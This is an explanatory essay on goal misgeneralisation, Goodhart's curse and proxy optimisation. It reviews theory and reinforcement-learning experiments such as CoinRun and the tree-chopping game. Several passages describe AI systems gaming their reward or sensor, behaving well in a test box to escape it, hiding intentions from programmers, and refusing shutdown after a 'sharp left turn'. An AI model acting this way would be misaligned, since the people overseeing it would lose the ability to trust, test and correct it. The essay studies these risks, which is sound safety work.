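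The robot's scores show how such a sequence works. Any trick that makes the sensor read zero scores 10 minus its effort, so every trick with an effort below 3 beats vacuuming, which scores 7. Suppose that taping over the sensor takes an effort of 1, putting a box in front of it takes 2, and turning it to the wall takes 2.5. If the designers penalise tape, the robot uses the box and scores 8. If they penalise the box too, it turns the sensor and scores 7.5. When they have penalised all three, it vacuums again. The robot now behaves as intended, but its goal is as wrong as before, so the next tool that brings another trick's effort below 3 will restart the process. The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly. Similar behaviours are likely to score well for the same reason.

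Arbital lists three preconditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever meets its criterion, so that blocking one route leads it to another. Second, the domain must be too complex for anyone to list the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, designers can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess programmers have one because the rules define a win, so they don't need to keep adding patches to specify which final positions are good.

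In a discussion below the entry, one commenter accepts the reasoning but doubts its relevance. He thinks any design of the form "maximise this, except by these bad methods" looks hopeless, and he expects reasonable developers to be working on something else. According to the reply, they disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. The heroin story may also not apply to trained networks, because its penalty is a term in a formula and covers exactly what it names. If training punishes a network for using tape, the network may become less inclined to use boxes as well. Experiments are needed to show how far such lessons spread.

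### Why the highest-scoring option is often a strange one

Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that the maximum of a goal tends to lie at an extreme of what is possible. An AI that maximises the number of smiles has a reason to make each smile as small as it can, to fit in more of them. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push all the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. For instance, maximising people's safety would reduce their freedom to nothing.

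Capping the score doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an agent gets 1 point if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. After adding four buckets, it might be 99.9% sure of success. It could raise that to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, and a maximiser will do so for an expected gain of 0.0009 points. Subtracting 0.001 points for each helper would stop it, but the designers would also need to have set a penalty for everything else the agent might do to become slightly surer.

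Yudkowsky presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis and expects it to be much less severe in less advanced agents. He connects the problem to gaining options because an agent can only go to extremes that it can reach.

### Goodhart's curse in numbers

The last mechanism is statistical. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it for control. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines this observation with the "optimizer's curse" from decision analysis, which is that the option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Goodhart's curse applies to an AI whose goal is an imperfect estimate of human values. When the AI searches for options that score highly, it also selects for errors in its goal.

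A small calculation shows how much damage this does. Give each option a true value V and an error X, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent sees only the score M = V + X and takes the option with the highest M. Since V and X vary equally, half of any score is error on average:

E[V | M] = M/2

The largest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54. Scores are √2 times as spread out as these draws, so the highest-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. The highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29.

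The gap between score and true value has grown from 1.09 to 2.29, so the agent's designers will be more disappointed, but they will also be better off because the true value has more than doubled. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in such cases. So when errors are independent and normal, adding options improves results and can't push V below 0, even though the results fall short of expectations.

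The result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. They are less rare under a *heavy-tailed* distribution. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of grossly overestimating each option, and otherwise measures it exactly. Each overestimate adds at least 100 points, and errors ten times as large are ten times as rare. True values are distributed as before.

| Number of options | Score of the best, normal errors | Its true value, normal errors | True value of the best, occasional gross errors |
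|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With 10 options, there is a 90% chance that none has a gross error, and the agent then finds the truly best one. With 1,000 options, about ten have gross errors. The agent picks the one with the largest error, whose true value is on average no better than that of an option picked at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* reaches the same conclusion, in the limit of strong selection, for any error that is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

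*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on a reward function learned from people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs depart from those of the original model. When the errors in the reward are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The paper shows that such policies exist, but not whether training would find them.

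Even "catastrophic" Goodhart in this sense only brings the agent back to the average option. Whether that is harmful depends on how good the average option is. Its value is 0 in the table, but a robot arm making random movements in a kitchen could do damage.

Errors can also do harm without heavy tails if they are largest for the worst options. Arbital gives an example with five actions that are each worth $10 and five that are each worth −$20. The agent's estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the good actions and $100 for the bad ones. If only the good five are available, the agent gets $10. If all ten are available, it has about a 90% chance of picking a bad one, because at least one of the bad actions' estimates will probably exceed the highest estimate for a good action, which is typically about $12. Its average result is then about −$17, compared with −$5 for picking at random.

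In this example, gaining options turns a benefit into a loss. The set-up resembles option expansion because training feedback covers the familiar actions, so the learned goal is likely to be least accurate about the new ones. An agent could discount its unreliable estimates, but only if it judged correctly how unreliable they were. The example also assumes that the new actions are bad on average. If they were also worth $10 each, the agent would get $10 however inaccurate its estimates were.

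*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes further, arguing that some gap between an AI's goal and its developers' intentions is inevitable, because training never fully achieves its objective and no formal objective fully expresses what people want. Since good outcomes under strong optimisation require narrow conditions, the paper describes it as plausible that true utility falls by default, possibly without limit. It is hard to dispute that some gap is inevitable. But all the calculations above include a gap, and true value rises in one, falls to zero in another and turns negative in the last. Not knowing which case applies is a good reason to be careful with strong optimisation, but it doesn't make the worst case the most likely. Arbital also concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse.

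### When the measure leaves something out

An agent can also raise its score by giving up things that the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this for a proxy that designers write down for an AI, but the mathematics is the same for a proxy that an AI has learned. The philosopher Sven Neth restates the model and criticises its key condition in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

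In the model, the state of the world s is a list of n features, such as how clean an office is and how much quiet its staff get. True utility u(s) rises with every feature, while the proxy û(s) depends on only some of them. Because features compete for limited resources, each state has a cost c(s) that rises with every feature. A state is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0 and no feature is below its lower bound.

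Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Neth illustrates the model with two features, x and y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

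2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Let x be cleanliness and y be quiet, and start at x = y = 3, where true utility is 6. This uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. A robot that maximises cleanliness can first use the 4 spare units, which raises x to 3.58 and true utility to 6.58, just short of the best possible 6.64. After that, it can only make the office cleaner by making it noisier. It ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, so true utility falls to 4.25.

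Suppose the robot may work only at night, which keeps y from falling below 3. It stops with true utility at 6.58, and cleanliness looks like an excellent proxy. If the office manager then allows it to work during the day, true utility falls to 4.25, though the robot's goal hasn't changed. Other new options have the opposite effect. If the resource limit rises from 20 to 100, the robot can take x to 6.63 with y still at 0, and the result is better than the starting point. In this model, the effect of a new option depends on whether it adds resources or lets the agent use up something that was out of its reach.

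Pushing omitted features to their minimum is not always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition for when it is, which they call *compactness*. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds, is closed and bounded. Roughly, one can't keep going in any direction without either losing utility or exceeding the limit. They prove that compactness holds exactly when, for every proxy and every level of utility, there is an omitted feature for which a low enough lower bound would cause maximising the proxy to eventually bring true utility down to that level or below.

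Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak to establish harm, because the lower bounds may not be low. If the office starts at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4, the same robot raises its utility to 4.25 even though compactness holds. He also considers the condition too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible level. If x + y is squeezed into a range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, compactness fails, but the robot still ends up in the same bad corner.

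He replaces it with two conditions. *Minimal balance* requires that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum whenever true utility is at its maximum. Maximising the proxy then falls short of the best possible outcome. *Actual balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. He calls the shortfall from the best outcome "ideal proxy loss" and the shortfall from the present "actual proxy loss". Starting from x = y = 2, the office has an ideal loss of 2.40 and an actual loss of −0.25, which is a gain. Starting from x = y = 3, the actual loss is 1.75.

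Neth's conditions are easier to interpret than compactness, but actual balance leaves very little to prove. If losing a feature entirely would be worse than the present, and the agent will reduce that feature to its minimum, harm follows directly. The remaining questions are whether an omitted feature matters that much and whether the agent can exhaust it. Neth also stresses that the results concern the long run and don't show how soon utility will fall. An agent that optimises weakly, or that its owners stop early, may do only good.

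### Would safety tests be enough?

If wider choices are the danger, developers could test an AI before giving it more options. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) describes this as an obvious reply to predictions of catastrophe. Developers would keep the AI in a "box", a closed environment that simulates real situations, and release it only after it had behaved well in many trials.

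In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom had already rejected judging an AI's safety by its behaviour in a box, because an unfriendly AI would behave well there in order to get out. Danaher compares this to sceptical theism, which holds that seemingly pointless suffering is no evidence against God, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly denies that seeming safe is evidence that an AI is safe. Danaher worries that if an AI can also hide how intelligent it is, a self-driving car might already be pretending to be safe while it waits for a chance to act. He argues that either this is absurd and Bostrom's idea needs revision, or it is a reason to stop all AI research now. He grants, though, that observations in a box support weaker conclusions than observations of the world at large.

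Yudkowsky's answer, recorded on Arbital, uses the example of a con man. Suppose a stranger is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let the stranger steal ten billion from you if they are a con man. Asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't help you find out, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If you thought there was a 10% chance that the stranger was a con man, you should still think so after receiving a thousand five-dollar bills.

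This is a good answer about deceptive agents, but it is much less relevant to honest ones. Like the cleaning robot, honest agents pursue their goals in the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, so the objection is right for them if the tests include the new options. Even then, an agent that later becomes better at planning will find options that the tested version could not.

Passing tests leaves the odds that an agent is deceptive unchanged only if the deception is perfect. Suppose a deceptive agent gives itself away in 1% of tests and a safe one never looks deceptive. The chance that the deceptive agent passes 500 independent tests is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Passing them all would reduce an initial 10% probability of deception to less than 0.1%. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore applies in full only to an agent that hardly ever slips, or whose slips all depend on situations the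 tests leave out.

His answer also allows for evidence other than outward behaviour. Developers could record an AI's thinking from the start, to catch its first intention to hide something before it learns to conceal that intention. Bostrom, whom Danaher quotes on this point, expects that moment to be brief, because the AI might quickly conceal that it had ever had the idea.

An agent can also change from honest to deceptive. The AI in the smiles story tickles people openly, and its programmers change its goal to rule that out. When it later discovers heroin, it remembers the programmers' response, predicts that they would intervene again, and decides to wait.

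## Human evolution as a comparison case

Human evolution is the only natural example that writers on AI regularly cite of drives that served a purpose until new options appeared. Natural selection favours traits that raise *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, but they wanted sex and liked sweet food, and these drives tracked reproduction and nutrition well while the options were few. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children, and the sweetener sucralose supplies almost no energy. Sucralose acts on the tongue's sweetness receptors much as tape acts on the cleaning robot's dust sensor.

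In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky observes that a human engineer who had just invented a planning mind would have made fitness its explicit goal and left it to work out that food and sex usually help. Such agents would have sex only to reproduce, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets reduced their fitness. Humans did not start to want fitness when they became able to reason about it.

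### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares predicts that some AI's abilities will start to carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and expects that the AI's good behaviour will not carry over with its abilities. The usual summary is that capabilities generalise further than alignment, where *alignment* means pursuing the intended goal.

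The prediction assumes that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than unintended goals. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Yudkowsky's version of the argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). False beliefs lead to failed predictions, so training keeps correcting them, but a goal that fits the training cases and diverges elsewhere produces no errors during training that would lead to its correction. Soares adds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. He compares these lessons to a well that systems slide into, and says that what the system is trying to achieve is a "free parameter" of the well. The cleaning robot will learn from experience what tape does, whether its goal is a clean floor or a zero reading.

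This explains how a wrong goal could survive while abilities improve. Soares also thinks that growing abilities will break good habits. He imagines a company that uses video games to train an AI to follow objectives written in English, let certain characters remove it from the game, and answer moral questions correctly. After the left turn, the AI still thinks accurately but no longer accepts shutdown, because a capable planner notices that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Soares says he is summarising his position more than arguing for it. This step most needs an argument, because it depends on how firmly training can fix a habit.

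Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will jump and that its goals will not keep up. The second prediction could be true without the first, since an agent that gained one new tool a month could still end up pursuing the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explains that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became a big one when people invented fast food. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases the book as arguing that people can infer little about what a mind will want outside training from how it was trained, and that nobody could easily have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. This claim is weaker than saying that the new wants will be harmful, but the unpredictability is still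 a problem for developers who have to decide in advance which options to allow.

Mechanize, an AI company, criticises the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* identifies the comparison with natural selection as the book's main argument against current training methods, so the book's case against those methods depends largely on whether the comparison holds.

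### Whether natural selection corresponds to training

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) points out that natural selection acted on genes, which build a brain with a learning process and a system of rewards. Each brain then learns its particular wants from its own experience.

He uses this to explain why human abilities rose so suddenly. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. In other animals, nearly all of this learning is lost when the individual dies. Once human culture passed on even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers have no comparable body of lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run.

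Pope also denies that modern people are trained systems that have met new options. People today grow up with ice cream, and their brains reward them for eating it, so they meet it during training. He therefore regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of the same kind of learner, rather than one learner moved from the ancestral environment to the modern one. If he is right, a taste for ice cream is closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralisation, as if the robot's designers had rewarded zero readings and left tape in the training room.

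Contraception fits his account less well. Many of the women who took the contraceptive pill when it came out in 1960 had grown up without it, so they judged this new option by desires they already had, as a trained agent does when it gains a tool.

Pope concludes that forecasts about AI should not use evolution at all, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that we shouldn't stop citing evolution altogether just because we can explain one development in human history, and that the same standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. This is a good reply to Pope's conclusion, but it does not address his explanation of the sudden rise. A commenter below Pope's essay challenges that explanation by pointing to a later jump, when farming societies rapidly outgrew other human groups that already had culture.

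*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests replacing natural selection with selective breeding, in which someone with a purpose chooses which animals to keep. Breeders are more like developers than natural selection is, but they can select only for behaviour that the animals' surroundings allow. They too can therefore miss a difference that appears when the animals have more options.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of training, and offers a story instead. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a learning process and a set of innate drives, tests them in Africa, sees that they do well, and returns in 2025. She finds people playing video games, taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them, and using hormonal birth control. She had seen some contraception and some drugs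 in her tests, but nothing that prepared her for these behaviours.

| | What corresponds to AI training | What contraception illustrates |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Natural selection | A trained goal that does not carry over to new options |
| Pope | Learning within a lifetime | A new training run with different experiences |
| Byrnes | Learning within a lifetime, with innate drives as the reward function | A designer who could not foresee what her creations would invent and want |

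Byrnes's version accepts Pope's main correction and still gives developers reason to worry, because they, like Ev, choose a reward function and test the result in a limited environment. It is weaker evidence, however, because Ev is fictional and Byrnes decides what surprises her.

### Whether feedback continues as options grow

Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. According to a summary of his essay *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope uses this difference to answer the ice-cream example. The ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a liking for it, but developers can penalise an AI for behaviour they don't want. This works for the cleaning robot if the inspector is still there when the robot first uses the tape. It is less reassuring where the first mistake is hard to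 notice or impossible to undo.

Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He lists eight methods and eleven technical advances and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs, although he wants researchers to measure how much they interfere. Most of the advances make training more efficient or more stable. Even if he is right, he has shown only that developers can reapply a method to a better model, not how a finished model will behave when it gains a new tool. He is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the feedback loops could lead them away from human values.

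Byrnes argues that the danger arises when people no longer take part in the process that creates new options. Humans generated ideas, kept the ones that held up and built on them, which radically changed their own environment. People who take part in every round of such a process can give feedback on each new option as it appears. Byrnes expects AI systems to eventually run the whole process without people, although in January 2025 he judged that no public model yet did so to a significant degree.

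One commenter answers that language models learn from a far more detailed account of human values than a few crude drives, and that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can correct problems as they arise. Byrnes replies that his concern is about a transition that has not happened yet, so the good behaviour of existing models cannot show whether he is right. Both replies are reasonable, and the main disagreement is whether the transition will be gradual enough for people to keep up.

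### Judging outcomes and achieving them

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) reverses the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so good judgement should extend further than ability. Reward models often consist of a small addition to a much larger model, and they work well with little effort. Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. Young children know what they want in unfamiliar situations long before they can get it. Byrnes uses himself as an example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one. People can therefore give an AI feedback about options that nobody has yet.

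An AI that judges well by human standards may still pursue something else. Soares argued that correct answers to moral questions are little reassurance. He notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a cleverer chimpanzee more likely than a cleverer squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of fitness. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* also denies that the main obstacle is an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want. It argues that training's bias towards simplicity helps intelligent behaviour generalise to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour.

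Millidge's example of children also partly supports his opponents. A child who likes every new kind of sweet is applying her own values to new situations very reliably. The new sweets are a problem because she applies those values so reliably, even though they no longer lead her to nutritious food.

Millidge also argues that when an AI is unsure how good an outcome is, it can assume the outcome is bad and will usually do fine. This caution would stop the robot from covering its sensor if the robot recognised a taped sensor as unfamiliar. But a reward model that depends only on the sensor reading would receive an ordinary zero, so it would not treat the outcome as uncertain.

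Millidge concedes that an agent optimising directly against a reward model could find the model's errors, and that he does not fully understand how training instils values in agents that do not plan explicitly. His essay gives good reasons to expect that AI systems will understand what people value, but weaker reasons to expect that they will act on those values.

### Whether people have changed their goals

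Some writers dispute that the human case is a failure. Byrnes reports Kaj Sotala's view that people still have and act on the drives that evolved in their ancestors, such as liking sweet tastes and wanting sex. On this view, someone who uses contraception is satisfying an evolved drive in a new way.

This is probably right about the drives, but it does not count against the comparison. The cleaning robot also kept its goal when it got an arm, but the action that best satisfied that goal changed. The general argument about wider option sets works the same way. In another of Byrnes's examples, people dislike some of their own drives and take drugs to alter them. That is closer to a real change of goal, and the robot case has no equivalent.

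Byrnes also summarises essays by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who argue that humans have done rather well by the standard of natural selection. In his summary, they concede that most countries have birth rates well below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed for a stable population, but they argue that the species has not died out, most people still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes stresses that people do not explicitly want to maximise their fitness. If they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

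The two sides use different standards. People fall far short of the highest fitness they could achieve, but they have done much better than going extinct. Evolution also had no intentions, so neither standard is the intended one. Byrnes imagines medicine replacing DNA with another molecule, and observes that Ev might be pleased or horrified depending on which goal we invent for her. AI developers do have intentions, so for AI the question of which standard was intended at least has an answer.

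### How much one case can establish

The human case shows that a process can select strongly for one result and produce capable agents who pursue something else, and that new technology can widen the gap. But one case is weak evidence of how often this happens. If we start by considering every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after one failure in one case the expected rate is two thirds, with a 95% credible interval of 16% to 99%. The calculation also assumes that AI training is the same kind of process as natural selection, which Pope denies, and that the human case counts as a failure, which Cannell and Grace dispute.

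A character in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* defends the comparison by arguing that evolution is our only example of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. That is a reason to study evolution closely, but it doesn't make the example more representative. A commenter below Soares's post objects, more practically, that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so citing humans without examining the differences cannot show which methods will fail.

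*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about how trained AI systems behave in new situations, even if poor, is now much better than the analogy. Soares and Byrnes would answer that systems from before the left turn reveal little about systems after it. That answer defends the prediction of a sudden, general change against this evidence, but it also makes the prediction very hard to test in advance. The more modest claim is that a trained agent's goal can diverge from the intended one when the agent gains a new option. This claim does not require a left turn, and experimenters can test it by giving an agent such an option.

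## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Several experiments have shown trained agents competently pursuing the wrong goal, but most changed the agent's environment rather than its options. The best-known experiments date from 2022 and used small neural networks, each trained from scratch on one simple game. Later studies have corrected some of their details.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training on varied levels had made them skilful but had not taught them to pursue the coin.

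Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of training levels had this change, and higher shares helped further.

The 2% figure does not hold for other games. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games in which a mouse could learn a proxy, and varied the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough for ordinary training to produce the intended goal. It took about 10% when the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay, and also in a maze with keys and chests.

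They also proved that a small share of revealing levels may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is revealing. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere, and otherwise plays perfectly, has an average score at most α below the best possible. If training only gets agents to within ε of the best score, and α ≤ ε, it could produce this agent. With 2% of revealing levels in CoinRun, ignoring the coin lowers the average score by at most 0.2 of the 10 points. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can persist when the loss is this small, and in CoinRun it mostly did not.

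For an option that is blocked throughout training, the share of situations that reveal what the agent would do with it is zero.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and varied the coin's position in a different way, placing it anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level. Langosco and colleagues similarly placed cheese within a region around the top right corner of a maze, but their agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the game, and a developer who doesn't know which proxy to worry about has no general threshold to rely on.

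### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so the share of coins collected is a misleading measure of its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and getting past obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

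Shah and colleagues also checked this by making the coin invisible, which hardly changed their agent's average reward. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would, so some agents may be slightly attracted to the coin. Armstrong and colleagues promote a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI, but their measurements of the standard agent do not depend on it.

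### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agents had an *actor*, which chose actions, and a *critic*, which predicted future reward. Training used the critic's predictions to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

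In the test with a permeable end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, although the actor always ran through it. During training, "go right" and "go to the wall" had led to the same behaviour because the agent could not go past the wall. Making the wall permeable showed that the actor had learned "go right", while the critic had learned something closer to "go to the wall".

In this experiment, a frozen agent really gained a new option, and its training feedback had been correct. However, the agent also missed coins when the wall was solid, so the new option revealed more about the failure but did not cause it.

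### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This looked like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the result by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and testing them on more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that agents learn to detect the target through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed, the number that sets the random starting point, could change an agent's preference. Some seeds also produced agents that behaved very atypically in new situations. Testing one agent can therefore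 reveal that agent's goal, but it is weak evidence of what the same training would produce next time.

### Keys and chests

In another maze game, an agent earns reward for opening chests, and opening a chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Since every key could open a chest, collecting as many keys as possible was a good strategy. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

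The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent was distracted by the keys it already held, which were displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learned to value keys partly because keys come more often than rewards.

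The keys-and-chests test resembles option expansion more than moving a coin does. Collecting more keys than there are chests was impossible in training, but an agent that had learned to pursue keys could do it once keys were plentiful. The test also changed the number of chests, so it does not isolate the effect of the new option. Collecting extra keys did harm mostly by delaying the agent, which lowers the value of later rewards, though it could also lead the agent to leave chests unopened.

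### More time

Shah and colleagues' monster game comes closer to isolating one change. The agent moves on a 14 × 14 grid with five monsters, five apples and five shields. Only apples earn points. A shield destroys the next monster that catches the agent, but is used up in the collision. Agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. Agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Both of these groups picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random once they had destroyed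 the monsters.

The failure disappeared when training episodes were long enough to include periods without monsters. It was also only partial, since the agents trained on 25 steps still ate apples and their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. The experiment is good evidence that extra time alone can expose a wrong goal, because the feedback was correct, the agent was frozen and the available actions did not change. It does not show how an agent treats a kind of action it has never had.

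### More skill

Shah and colleagues' tree game has no separate test phase, because the agent never stops learning. It earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees. When n trees are left, and n is below 10, the chance that a new one appears at each step is

r = max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. In the long run, the agent can't chop trees faster than they grow, so it does best by leaving most of them standing.

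At first, the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so every improvement in its chopping increased its reward. That feedback was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. As the agent became skilled, it kept chopping even when only one to three trees remained, and cleared most of the 256 copies of the grid it was training on. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees were left.

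Here, the agent was at first too clumsy to destroy the forest and gained that option by becoming more skilful. But its behaviour may reflect ignorance more than a wrong goal. An agent that wanted a lasting harvest, but had not yet learned that an empty grid stays empty, would have acted the same way. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task, and its slow recovery makes this doubtful. However, the slow recovery is weak evidence that it lacked the ability, because an agent on an empty grid has almost nothing to learn from.

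Continued feedback corrected the agent's behaviour only because trees could grow back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the agent destroyed all the trees and never recovered.

### How common is the failure?

Shah and colleagues caution that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralisation, so the examples provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice. To measure this more systematically, they suggest taking features that never vary in training, varying them one at a time, and counting how many produce the failure.

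Shah and colleagues found one case of goal misgeneralisation in an agent that another team had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and had learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always chose wrongly, the agent followed it, lost points at each wrong sphere and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence that something was wrong. The failure can therefore arise without anyone arranging it in training, but the test changed the partner's behaviour and not the agent's options.

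### Finer control under a wrong reward

Experiments with a deliberately wrong reward can show what happens when an agent has more ways to pursue it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and also measured the agents' results on the true reward. The agents controlled traffic, set rules during a simulated COVID epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient and played the video game Riverraid. The researchers mainly varied the size of the agents' networks, in some tasks by a factor of 10,000.

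For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. For four of those five, it fell sharply at some point, and the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as well. Three of these sharp drops occurred in traffic control and one in the epidemic. In Riverraid, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew, but training for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised and then lowered it.

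In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to join a busy highway. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway could drive faster. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the cars on the ramp stayed stopped.

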